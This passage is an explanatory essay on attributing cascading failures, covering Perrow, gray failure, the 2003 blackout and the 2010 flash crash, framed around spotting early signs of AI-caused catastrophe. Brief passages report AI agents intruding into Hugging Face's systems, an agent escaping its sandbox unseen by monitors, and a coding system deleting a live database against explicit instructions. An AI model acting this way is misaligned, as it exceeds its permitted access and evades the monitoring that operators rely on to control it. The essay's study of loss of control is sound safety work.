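# Why the first sign of an AI-caused catastrophe may be obscure: tracing cascading failures to a cause

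## What it means to trace a cascade to its cause

A cascade, or cascading failure, is a sequence in which one component's failure overloads or disables others, which then fail in turn. Cascades occur in power grids, financial markets and cloud computing services, and the first fault people notice is often not the one that started the cascade. An AI system could now be the starting point. What people would see first if an AI system began to cause serious harm, and whether they would recognize it, stopped being a hypothetical question in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction. From outside, its actions can look like a software bug, an operator's mistake or the work of human hackers.

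Attribution means establishing what caused an incident, which can mean finding either the mechanism or the responsible actor. The mechanism might be a wrong setting that let a server run out of memory, in which case the actor is whoever or whatever chose that setting. Investigators can identify one without the other, and identifying both still doesn't establish whether anyone could have known in time to act.

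### An outage at a hospital

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on a main server, with a second server as backup. At two in the morning, a billing program that runs once a quarter floods the main server with requests and crashes it. Traffic moves to the backup, which a technician set up in the spring with too little memory, and it crashes too. The pharmacy and laboratory programs, which look up every patient in the records, stall. The first crash triggered an alarm, but the night engineer had muted it after a week of false alarms. At six, a pharmacist calls the printer contractor to report that the label printer has broken.

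The printer works properly and is only the first place where the cascade reached someone who complained. The trigger, the event that starts a cascade, was the billing program's run, which finished at two minutes past two. Triggers can be this minor, and can be over before anyone looks. The backup's shortage of memory was a latent fault, a defect that sits unnoticed until other conditions bring it out. The shortage and the muted alarm were both contributing causes, meaning that each helped produce the outcome but would not have produced it alone.

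In another version of the story, the billing program does no harm, and both servers crash because the hospital installed a faulty software update on each of them the evening before. The update is a common cause, a single factor that produces several failures that look separate. Common causes make backups less reliable than they would be if failures were independent. If each server fails on one night in a thousand, independently of the other, both fail on one night in a million. But the chance of losing both is at least the chance of a bad update if one such update can stop them both.

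Rayo and colleagues found hidden links of this kind when they re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, according to a summary in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). In some aircraft, the automation was complex enough to conceal connections between supposedly redundant parts, which therefore behaved like a single point of failure.

### The but-for test

Lawyers and engineers commonly use the but-for test, which counts X as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without X. By this test the billing program caused the hospital's outage, since the main server would have kept running without it. But four other conditions also pass: the main server's low limit on requests, the backup's lack of memory, the muted alarm (had it sounded, the engineer would have had the servers up again by half past two) and the design that made the pharmacy depend on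 live records. The test rules out irrelevant facts such as the weather, but it doesn't rank the five causes, so a newspaper could print any of them as "the cause" without making a factual error.

The test goes wrong in the opposite direction when there are two causes and each is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose that at two o'clock an AI agent on a maintenance task also deleted the records from both servers. The pharmacy would still have no records at six without the billing program or, given the other conditions, without the agent. Neither passes the test, so the outage appears to have no cause, and the agent's developer and the billing department can each truthfully say that it would have happened without them.

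A well-known fix is to count a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. The billing program belongs to one such set and the agent's deletion to another, so both now count. The fix does not solve the other problem, because all five of the original conditions still qualify as causes.

Both versions also depend on a claim about what would have happened if the alarm had been on. Nobody can rerun the night to check. The engineer might have slept through the noise or restarted the wrong machine, and in a system with many interacting parts, such guesses become less reliable the further they depart from what happened.

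### Accidents without a root cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an account of such accidents after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. In one of his examples, a cracked coffee pot leaves a person rushing to a job interview, and in their hurry they lock their keys indoors. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus stoppage has left no free taxis, so they miss the interview. Perrow did not blame any single fault. Each was ordinary and had a backup, but the backups depended on one another because the stoppage that halted the buses also made taxis unavailable.

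AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, on a US government patient-safety site, explains the two properties that make such accidents likely in Perrow's theory. Perrow calls a system complex when no one operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to, and tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. Many health-care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. According to the theory, when a system has both properties, a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to improve safety. Researchers who study organisations with long safe records in dangerous work dispute this. The case for obscure first signs depends only on Perrow's weaker claim that, for some critical period, the people running the system may be unable to understand what is happening to it.

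In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argued that naming one root cause after an accident is "fundamentally wrong". Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, which mostly work, so a disaster requires several small failures to combine. Each failure is necessary, but only the combination is sufficient. Flaws are always present, because removing them all costs too much and it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will matter. A complex system in normal service is therefore partly broken, and people keep it running. Cook attributed the habit of naming a single root cause to a social need for something to blame.

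Hindsight strengthens the habit of blaming a single cause, because people who know how a story ended overrate how visible the signs were. After the hospital's outage, muting the alarm looks negligent, but that alarm had been false every time in the week before, and operators take similar gambles every night, usually without loss. An essay for software engineers, *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), agrees with Cook and adds that engineers who are uncomfortable talking about mistakes want the investigation over with, and that naming a single cause is the quickest way to end it.

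An investigator can accept all of Cook's account and still ask which change would prevent a recurrence. The hospital has to decide where to spend its money, and "many things combined" doesn't help with that decision because it is true of every serious accident. Moving the billing program to a quieter hour removes one trigger, while giving the backup enough memory protects the hospital against any surge of similar size, whatever starts it.

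Cook anticipated part of this. An exact repeat of an accident is already very unlikely because the mix of latent faults keeps changing, and the usual remedies add parts and connections that can also fail. A second alarm, for instance, may only give the night engineer another alarm to mute. So the reply works only when the remedy covers a whole class of failures rather than just the last accident.

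### Failures that outlast their trigger

Metastable failures in computer systems are a case where the choice of cause makes a practical difference. In these failures, which Bronson and colleagues described in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), a feedback loop keeps a system down after the trigger has gone. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) described the result as a "down but up" state, in which the machines are running but doing nothing useful.

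This could happen at the hospital. Suppose the main server can answer 100 requests a second and ordinary demand at night is 80. The server crashes at two and restarts by itself at five past, by which time the billing program has finished. Meanwhile the pharmacy, laboratory and ward programs have had no answers, and each resends its requests after a few seconds. If every request now arrives three times, the server receives 240 a second. It falls behind and spends its time on requests that have already timed out and been resent, which keeps the figure at 240. In general, with ordinary demand *d*, capacity *c* and *k* copies of each request, the server can catch up only if *k* × *d* is less than *c*. That was true before the crash, when *k* was 1. Now that *k* is 3, the engineer has to cut real demand below about 33 a second, turning away well over half the hospital's requests, before the queue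 will clear.

An engineer who arrives at six finds a healthy server flooded with traffic from the hospital's own programs. The traffic might look like an attack. The billing program is not running and does not appear on any screen.

Bronson and colleagues consider the loop, rather than the trigger, the root cause of such a failure. Many different triggers can push a system into the same state, so fixing the loop is more likely to prevent the next outage. Brooker, who quoted the passage, did not think it controversial. This approach chooses the root cause that is most useful to fix, and it mostly avoids Cook's objection because it also covers triggers that nobody has thought of yet. But it can make attribution harder, since a team that fixes the loop and moves on may never learn what set it off. That is tolerable if the trigger was a billing program, but much less so if it was an AI agent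 doing something its operators had forbidden.

### Failures that monitors miss

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to describe faults that users can see but monitoring systems can't. It defines a system as being in gray failure when at least one application that relies on it detects a problem but the system's own failure detector does not. This can easily happen with servers that send a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that they are running, as many do. If the part that handles requests is stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the detector records a working server while every customer gets an error.

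In one of the Azure incidents, a gray failure became a cascade. A storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug in its reporting hid this from the program that assigned new data to servers. The program kept sending it data until it crashed and rebooted. After the reboot the server looked healthy, so it received more data and crashed again. Eventually a detector flagged the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. This shifted its load to the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. Each automatic step was a sensible response to an ordinary crash, and the cascade was well advanced before the system's monitoring detected the real problem.

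Huang and colleagues found the same progression elsewhere. The system first suppresses a latent fault, then users have problems that monitors don't detect, and finally the system fails completely. A warning would be most useful in the middle period, when users have the evidence.

Gray failure can also make one fault look like many. Suppose a data centre has *n* central switches, and answering one request means contacting *m* other servers, each through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that the request passes through any given switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is about 99.7%. A single switch that silently drops some traffic will therefore slow nearly every request, and dozens of applications will seem to develop separate faults at once. Extra switches protect against clean breakdowns, but they raise the odds that at least one switch is faulty in this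 way.

When a failure cascades, blame often falls where the symptom appears. At Azure, a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) may crash because it has lost contact with its disk, which sits in a different cluster across the network. If no detector catches the storage or network fault, the computing team gets the blame. Huang and colleagues had seen teams accuse one another because none had clear evidence. When they mapped disk failures from many machines onto the layout of the network, they could often trace the fault to an overloaded storage cluster or a switch that had rebooted without warning. Their broader claim that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents rests on their experience at one company, though few outsiders have the data to check it.

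### Diagnosis while the fault spreads

The operators of a hospital network or a power grid have to find a fault while the system keeps running and deteriorating. Woods and Patterson (2000) argued in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* that their work grows as the fault spreads. The fault disturbs connected components, so data change in many places and many alarms go off at once. Operators have more to watch and more hypotheses to weigh, and their existing plans no longer fit the situation. They also need people with other expertise, each of whom has to be briefed by someone who is already overloaded.

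Operators must protect the system while they diagnose the fault. *Translations Between Domains* (2014), an essay that applies Woods's research to software operations, quotes the term "safing" for this work. Safing can conflict with diagnosis, because every corrective action changes the evidence. One of the burdens Woods and Patterson list for operators is telling the effects of the fault from the effects of the attempts to fix it. When the hospital's engineer reboots the main server, this may erase the queue of waiting requests that would have pointed to the billing program. Whoever writes the postmortem, the later account of what happened and why, then has to work from the evidence that survived. For an AI agent, the most valuable surviving evidence is the transcript, the stored record of its reasoning, commands and results.

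Woods and Patterson's chapter describes a space shuttle launch in which controllers handled the conflict well. Minutes into the ascent, a controller saw hydraulic fluid dropping in one of the auxiliary power units. The drop clearly indicated a leak, but not its cause. A quick calculation put the leak below the limit for aborting, which had been set before the flight, and the shuttle went on to orbit. The team then changed the order in which the astronauts would shut down the power units to learn more about the leak, so the intervention itself produced evidence. But the symptom was unusually clear, and the controllers did not have to work out during the ascent how much leakage was too much.

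Automation makes the operator's job harder in some respects. The aviation re-analysis that Woods presented found that automated systems can mask the misbehaviour of other automated systems, and that too many alerts can hide the one cue that matters. Earlier attempts to automate the diagnosis also went badly. Woods and Patterson describe expert systems, the AI of the 1980s and 1990s, which delivered a finished explanation just when operators were busiest, so operators ignored them. Current AI is far more capable, but the complaint was about timing and attention more than wrong answers.

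### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer constrain or stop an AI system's harmful actions. Official definitions differ, so which incidents count depends on the definition used. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the main definitions as worded in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a US Senate bill is much broader than either, and includes an AI system that deviates from its operators' rules or acts beyond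 the scope they intended.

Stix and colleagues test the first two definitions against a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers the case because the system was not reliably under direction. But the company easily regained control, so the case falls outside the International AI Safety Report's wording. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, gives a definition somewhere between the two. It describes models that depart so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result.

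Definitions at both ends of this range work poorly as warnings. A broad definition covers events that already happen, and people who hear "loss of control" every week will stop listening. Under the narrow definition, nobody can be sure the term applies until attempts to regain control have failed.

Stix and colleagues instead propose degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that falls short of a national emergency, a threshold they set at roughly $1.4 billion of damage. "Bounded" loss of control is grave and hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They meant to sort cases by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they used one estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a costly event that ends quickly from one that nobody can stop. They also had few cases to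 plot, because only 12 passages in the 130 works they reviewed described a loss of control concretely enough to estimate the economic damage.

### Three steps of an early warning

An early warning is a signal that someone notices, interprets correctly and passes on while there is still time to change the outcome. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

People can notice a failure only if they or their instruments are monitoring the right place. Developers often run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from affecting other systems. If the agent finds a way out, a monitor that watches only the inside of the sandbox may record nothing unusual. This is another example of gray failure, except that the outside world, rather than the user, experiences the problem the monitor misses.

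Early signs of an AI-caused catastrophe are hard to interpret correctly because most strange events in computer systems have dull explanations. The researchers whom IST interviewed complain that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in AI products as "glitches". Those people are often right because of the base rate, which is how often an event happens in general, before considering evidence about a particular case. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 odd events involving AI agents are the start of a real loss of control. A detector that flags 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the harmless ones will raise 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. An engineer who calls every alert a glitch will be right about eleven times in twelve, but will miss every real case. The same problem faces anyone who counts on a warning shot, a limited AI-caused incident that shows people a larger danger before it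 arrives, and researchers disagree about whether such an incident would persuade anyone.

Passing a signal on means getting it to someone who can act on it. The hospital's pharmacist noticed a fault promptly but told the printer contractor, who could do nothing about a records server. Shuttle mission control had a better arrangement because its controllers worked on shared audio channels. When the mechanical systems team told the flight director about the leak, the controllers of other systems overheard. Those whose equipment it might affect got in touch on their own initiative, so nobody had to work out in advance who they were.

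## The 2003 North American blackout: the alarm system failed first

A warning can reach people with the authority to act and still have no effect, if they trust an instrument that has stopped working. This happened on 14 August 2003 in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The blackout that followed cut off an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The grid lost 61,800 megawatts of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days.

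Power companies cannot store electricity cheaply in bulk, and it flows along every available path between generators and customers. When a line disconnects, or "trips", the power it carried moves at once to the remaining lines. North American operators therefore had to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line or generator, and after such a loss they had 30 minutes to make it ready for the next one. If they didn't know that a line had tripped, they wouldn't know that the 30 minutes had begun.

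### The afternoon in order

The first failure was at the Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional coordinator that monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours. MISO had a program called a state estimator, which built a model of the grid from measurements across the region. A second program used the model to predict which further losses would cause overloads. At about 12:15, the estimator's result had too large an error because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this by about 13:00 but then went to lunch, forgetting to switch the estimator's five-minute timer back on.

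Staff noticed the omission at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped, and the estimator failed again because the model showed that line as working. Shortly after 15:00 an engineer identified the line, but MISO's operators wrongly said it was in service. A call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, corrected the error at about 15:30. MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the grid began to collapse.

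At 13:31, Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie, had shut down. FirstEnergy had to import more power into Cleveland and Akron, which put more load on its lines, though they stayed within their limits.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. It was supposed to alert operators, with sounds and on-screen messages, whenever important equipment changed state. The program stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up. At 14:41 the server that hosted it failed. The system automatically moved the server's programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

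Both failures sent automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen, as in a gray failure. The staff did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again, and nobody there had told them the alarms had stopped.

FirstEnergy lost three 345,000-volt lines, starting with Harding-Chamberlin at 15:05:41, three minutes before that restart. Harding-Chamberlin hit a tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Hanna-Juniper followed at 15:32:03, at 88% of its rating, and Star-South Canton at 15:41:35, at 93% of its emergency rating. The task force blamed the trees, which had grown so tall that the lines hit them under ordinary operating conditions. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) instead describes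 the lines as sagging into the trees, and lines do sag as they heat up.

The power shifted to smaller, 138,000-volt lines around Akron. These began to trip at 15:39, and sixteen eventually failed. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, closing the last 345,000-volt route into northern Ohio from eastern Ohio. Its protective relay disconnected it, as designed, because the readings matched those of a distant short circuit. The line had such high current and low voltage because it was overloaded, not because it had touched a tree. Relays on other overloaded lines then did the same across a widening area. By 16:13 the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

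The task force dated the start of the cascade to the loss of the Sammis-Star line, because no human intervention could have stopped it after that. In the broader sense of "cascade", it had begun an hour earlier.

### Silent alarms and telephone calls

No one can watch every measurement on a power grid, so operators rely on alarms to alert them to changes. Few alarms sound when a grid is healthy, so the silence did not reveal that FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, and the system had no way to signal its own failure. Most of the underlying data still arrived, and the operators could have found the tripped lines by searching screen after screen, but they had no reason to start. The control room also lacked a wall map, common elsewhere, that might have shown which lines were out. Some of its paper charts had gone flat, with the pens repeating the last valid reading, and the investigators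 found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

Outsiders noticed much sooner. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility at the other end of the Star-South Canton line, called to ask about a brief trip of the line five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators, whose alarms had failed, had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, after equipment at its own substation had confirmed the trip, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. This persuaded AEP's staff, who decided a minute later that their own correct record was a "fluke".

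From 15:35 power plants were calling as well. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators now agreed something was wrong, but thought it was probably "somebody else's problem". At 15:41 the lights flickered in their own building as it lost grid power and switched to its emergency supply. A minute later one of them told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating, which is the first clear evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the fault. At 15:56, when PJM called about an overload on Sammis-Star, FirstEnergy's staff still thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

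The calls were harder to interpret at the time than they seem in hindsight. A disturbance on one part of a grid shows up on others, so operators can't tell from a voltage spike at a power plant whose line has failed. A tree-trimming crew added to the confusion when it saw the Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree but reported it as a different line nearby, on which the operator could see power flowing. The calls also went to different people, who worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what they had heard. Woods's research on diagnosis during a cascade concerns operators with too much to interpret, but these operators had almost nothing on their screens until the last half hour.

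One operator may have known that the alarms had failed almost an hour before the first line tripped, and told nobody. The log of the control room's western desk records the loss of alarms at 14:14, while the eastern desk's log records it at 15:45. The task force could not establish whether the operator wrote the 14:14 entry at the time or added it later.

MISO also had data that could have corrected FirstEnergy's view. Its computers received the signal that switches had opened on the Harding-Chamberlin line, but displayed it as a change in the switches, so operators had to look up which line they belonged to. The operators did not discover the loss of the line until that evening, when they went through the log.

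Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the opposite problem in 1979. So many alarms sounded at once that they could not pick out the important ones. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Like the operators in Ohio, they mistakenly assumed that their instruments showed the actual state of the equipment. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of what the system held. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment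 failures and deficient training had both contributed to the staff's failure to recognise the plant's actual condition.

### The Blaster worm as a suspect

Three days before the blackout, a worm called Blaster began to spread across the internet. The security technologist Bruce Schneier noted in *Blaster and the Great Blackout* that it hit more than a million Windows computers in the following days. The timing made people suspicious, as it did again in November 2026, when a run of outages raised fears of an attack. In 2003 people also had other reasons for suspicion. Another worm, Slammer, had disabled monitoring computers at FirstEnergy's idle Davis-Besse nuclear plant that January, and the company's main and backup servers had both failed just before the blackout.

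Versions of the theory contradicted one another. Gary Seifert, a researcher at a US Department of Energy laboratory, said that Blaster had not affected the control systems internally but had delayed the data that utilities received from other networks, according to the press report *blaster worm linked to severity of blackout* (2003). Nicholas Weaver, in the mailing-list post *Blaster / Power Outage Follow up*, thought that the worm produced too little traffic to do that. He suspected instead that it had infected the control computers directly, because a FirstEnergy operator had said on a call, "We have no clue", and complained about the computer. The antivirus researcher Mikko Hypponen thought that Blaster did not cause the blackout but that the blackout would not have happened without it, according to a column reposted by Capitalism Magazine (2003).

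FirstEnergy's chief executive, Peter Burg, told Congress in September that the company's grid computers did not use Microsoft software, according to Electricity Forum's *'Slammer' Virus Didn't Cause Outage*. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim was easy to check. The alarm software was part of a General Electric system called XA/21, which did not run on Windows, so the Blaster worm could not infect it. Even so, The Register reported that GE did not at first rule out an indirect role for the worm, because nobody yet knew what had gone wrong.

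The task force asked a separate security group to investigate whether a computer worm had contributed to the blackout. The group interviewed software vendors and grid operators, and reviewed a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that modelled the worm's spread and compared it with the blackout. It found no evidence that any worm or virus had affected the power systems of the companies directly involved. The group also examined a claim of responsibility attributed to al-Qaeda, which an FBI official said appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking".

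The group first published its findings in an interim report in November 2003. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure*, was "not so sure" that the official answer was right. He complained that the investigators had not explained why so many of FirstEnergy's computers, both main and backup, failed at about the same time. TaoSecurity's *Bruce Schneier on Northeast Blackout* (2003) quotes him calling the coincidence "too obvious to ignore".

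The two server failures were linked by the backup arrangement, which was meant to protect against failure. It transferred to the backup server the same stalled program that had helped bring down the main one.

The security group's search was narrower than its confident wording suggests. The group decided it did not need to analyse the logs of routers, firewalls and intrusion detection systems, because interviews, telephone transcripts and intelligence reports had given it enough certainty. The case for ruling out Blaster therefore became much stronger once engineers could explain the alarm failure without it. Seifert's more modest claim about slow data links is harder to exclude completely, but FirstEnergy and MISO missed the tripped lines for reasons the investigators could identify, and none involved a slow link.

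### How engineers found the alarm fault

Finding out why the alarm system failed took about eight weeks. The Register reported that half a dozen GE employees, working with FirstEnergy and the consultancy KEMA, went through roughly a million lines of alarm-processing code. They found a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. A coding mistake let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

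The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, during an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid, so it was very hard to reproduce. In a simple model of the fault, two processes each write to the same data *r* times a second, at random moments, and each write takes *w* seconds. As long as writes are short and fairly rare, they overlap about 2*r*²*w* times a second. If *w* is tiny, engineers can run the program for months without seeing an overlap. The GE team eventually reproduced the crash in a laboratory in Florida by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms, which is equivalent to increasing *w* in the model.

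The same formula suggests that the fault was most likely to appear at the worst time, during the burst of alarms that a real grid problem sets off. Because *r* is squared, ten times as many alarms produce a hundred times as many overlaps.

GE's Mike Unum said that XA/21 systems had run for more than three million hours without this bug appearing, and doubted that more testing would have found it. If failures came at a constant rate, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about once in a million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system, running it for a combined total of nearly 900,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with a failure somewhere in the world every year or so.

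Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, disputed that such faults are inherent in software. He told The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building them robustly, and pointed to a small software flaw that had spread across AT&T's telephone network in 1990. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute sided with GE, arguing that some faults in complex code will survive any amount of testing.

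FirstEnergy could have protected itself without settling that argument. Its alarms had failed before, although not in this way, and one operator told investigators that the failure had not surprised him. A simple test alarm every few minutes would have shown that the alarms had stopped working, whatever the cause. Restarting the whole system would also have fixed the fault, as it did early the next morning. The staff considered a restart at 15:42 but decided against it, because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was already precarious.

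In November 2003, weeks after the engineers had found the bug, task force members still said it was unclear whether the software had malfunctioned, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. FirstEnergy described the bug to reporters the following February, six months after the blackout.

### Four groups of causes

The task force named four groups of causes:

1. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was, and FirstEnergy did not run it with suitable voltage limits.
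2. FirstEnergy's staff did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating.
3. FirstEnergy had not kept the trees under its lines short enough.
4. The organisations that coordinated the regional grid, MISO and PJM, did not provide effective help with diagnosis as events unfolded.

Investigators added the first group after the interim report, following further analysis. The third was a common cause in the strict sense, because one neglected task caused the loss of all three 345,000-volt lines that failed before Sammis-Star.

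The investigators found several causes partly because of how they defined the word. They tied a cause to the organisations "whose duties and responsibilities were to anticipate and prepare" for things going wrong, and several organisations had failed in such duties. The definition also excluded physical conditions. A shortage of reactive power, the part of the electricity supply that holds up voltage, was an issue on the day but "not a cause in itself", because someone should have managed it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) nevertheless listed that shortage among the official causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's standards body, NERC, also excludes physical conditions and argues more bluntly that blaming a tree for touching a line "serves no useful purpose".

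Attributing the blackout to responsible actors identifies people who can prevent a repeat, but it can obscure how the failure happened. None of the four groups explicitly includes the coding error in GE's software. The error is covered only indirectly, through FirstEnergy's lack of procedures for checking that its monitoring tools worked.

Whether the loss of the Eastlake 5 generator counts as a cause depends on the definition of "cause". Investigators simulated the grid after the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line and found that some further single losses would have pushed lines past their emergency limits, but not if Eastlake 5 had been running. The generator's loss may therefore pass the but-for test, although the trees would still have been in the way. The task force called it a significant factor but not a cause, reasoning that operators must run the system they have. At 15:05, just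 before the first line tripped, that system could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses.

Investigators were less certain about how the blackout spread. So many lines and generators failed that plotting two or three seconds of events took weeks, an investigator explained in Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*. When the final report came out, the computer simulation had covered events up to 16:10:40. The task force offered its account of everything later as its best hypothesis and warned that a complete proof might never be possible.

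The task force also calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have averted the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's load that day. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and by 15:46, when its staff and neighbours had begun to grasp the danger, it may already have been too late. To act earlier, an operator would have had to black out hundreds of thousands of people based only on a few phone calls, while their screen showed nothing wrong. One of the task force's 46 recommendations was to protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

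## The 2010 stock market flash crash: years of dispute over the cause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators published an explanation in less than five months, but it left out a trader whom prosecutors charged five years after the crash. It is still unclear how much he contributed, even though exchanges keep an electronic record of every order and trade, whereas the task force that investigated the 2003 blackout worked partly from handwritten logs and recorded telephone calls.

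### From 14:32 to 15:00

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on May 6, 2010. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the share-trading regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the early losses "significant, but not extraordinary" in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In the minutes before 14:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca. The rules allowed this when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

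At 14:32 a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trade electronically on the Chicago exchange run by CME Group. Selling them is a quick way to protect a portfolio against a general fall in shares. The manager used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

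High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, at first bought many of these contracts. Between 14:41 and 14:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings. Other automated traders were withdrawing, and the E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 14:45:28 CME's system paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have triggered a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. The price rose when trading resumed.

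Many individual shares kept falling. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share, had to display a price at all times. Some did so with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious offers had gone, automatic orders to sell at any price were filled at the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for a cent, while a few in the auction house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000.

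About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 14:40 price, and most of the others had recovered by 15:00. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 14:40 level. NBC Connecticut reported that the Dow Jones index closed 3.2% lower after being down by almost 1,000 points.

### A market event or a data fault

Many trading firms had software that paused automatically after a large price move so that staff could check whether the prices were real. A fall of 5% in a few minutes, with no news to explain it, looks much like corrupted data, and a firm that trades on wrong prices can lose a lot of money before anyone steps in. Firms also expected the exchanges to cancel some trades afterwards but didn't know which ones.

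Some of the data really were faulty, because feeds carrying prices from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) were running seconds late. Firms that compared the public feed with the exchange's own direct feed saw that the two disagreed, and some stopped trading as a result. Nanex, a market-data company, found that the delayed prices were time-stamped only when they left the queue, so old prices carried current times. A firm using only the public feed could not have detected the delay.

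Nanex argued that the data problems played a large part in the crash. In a passage quoted in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), it called the delays and a flood of quotes, together with the news from Greece and the sale of futures, "the beginning of the freak sell-off". The CFTC and SEC agreed that doubts about data had driven firms out of the market, but did not consider the delays the primary cause.

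Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, who had trusted screens that had stopped updating, the trading firms suspected that the fall in prices was an error when most of it was real. Pausing trading was prudent for each firm, but every pause removed a buyer, which pushed prices down further and gave the remaining firms more reason to suspect their data.

### The rumour of a typing error

Within hours, CNBC reported that a trader, possibly at Citigroup, might have typed "b" for billion instead of "m" for million. According to iTnews' *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses*, the supposed mistake was in an order for shares in Procter & Gamble, which fell by over a third that day. The story was plausible because traders do make such errors, and one would have explained both the sudden fall and the quick recovery.

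Citigroup replied that it had no evidence of a mistaken trade. The same day CME Group, which does not usually discuss named customers, said that Citigroup's trading in index futures did not look irregular. The order of events also counted against the theory. Procter & Gamble's shares reached their lowest price after the futures had begun to recover, so they could hardly have started the fall.

Treasury officials were meanwhile looking in the right place, though they did not know who was behind the selling. By about 18:00 they knew of "a huge, anomalous, unexplained surge in selling, it looks like in Chicago", according to a New York Times report quoted in *Market Selloff* (Calculated Risk, 2010).

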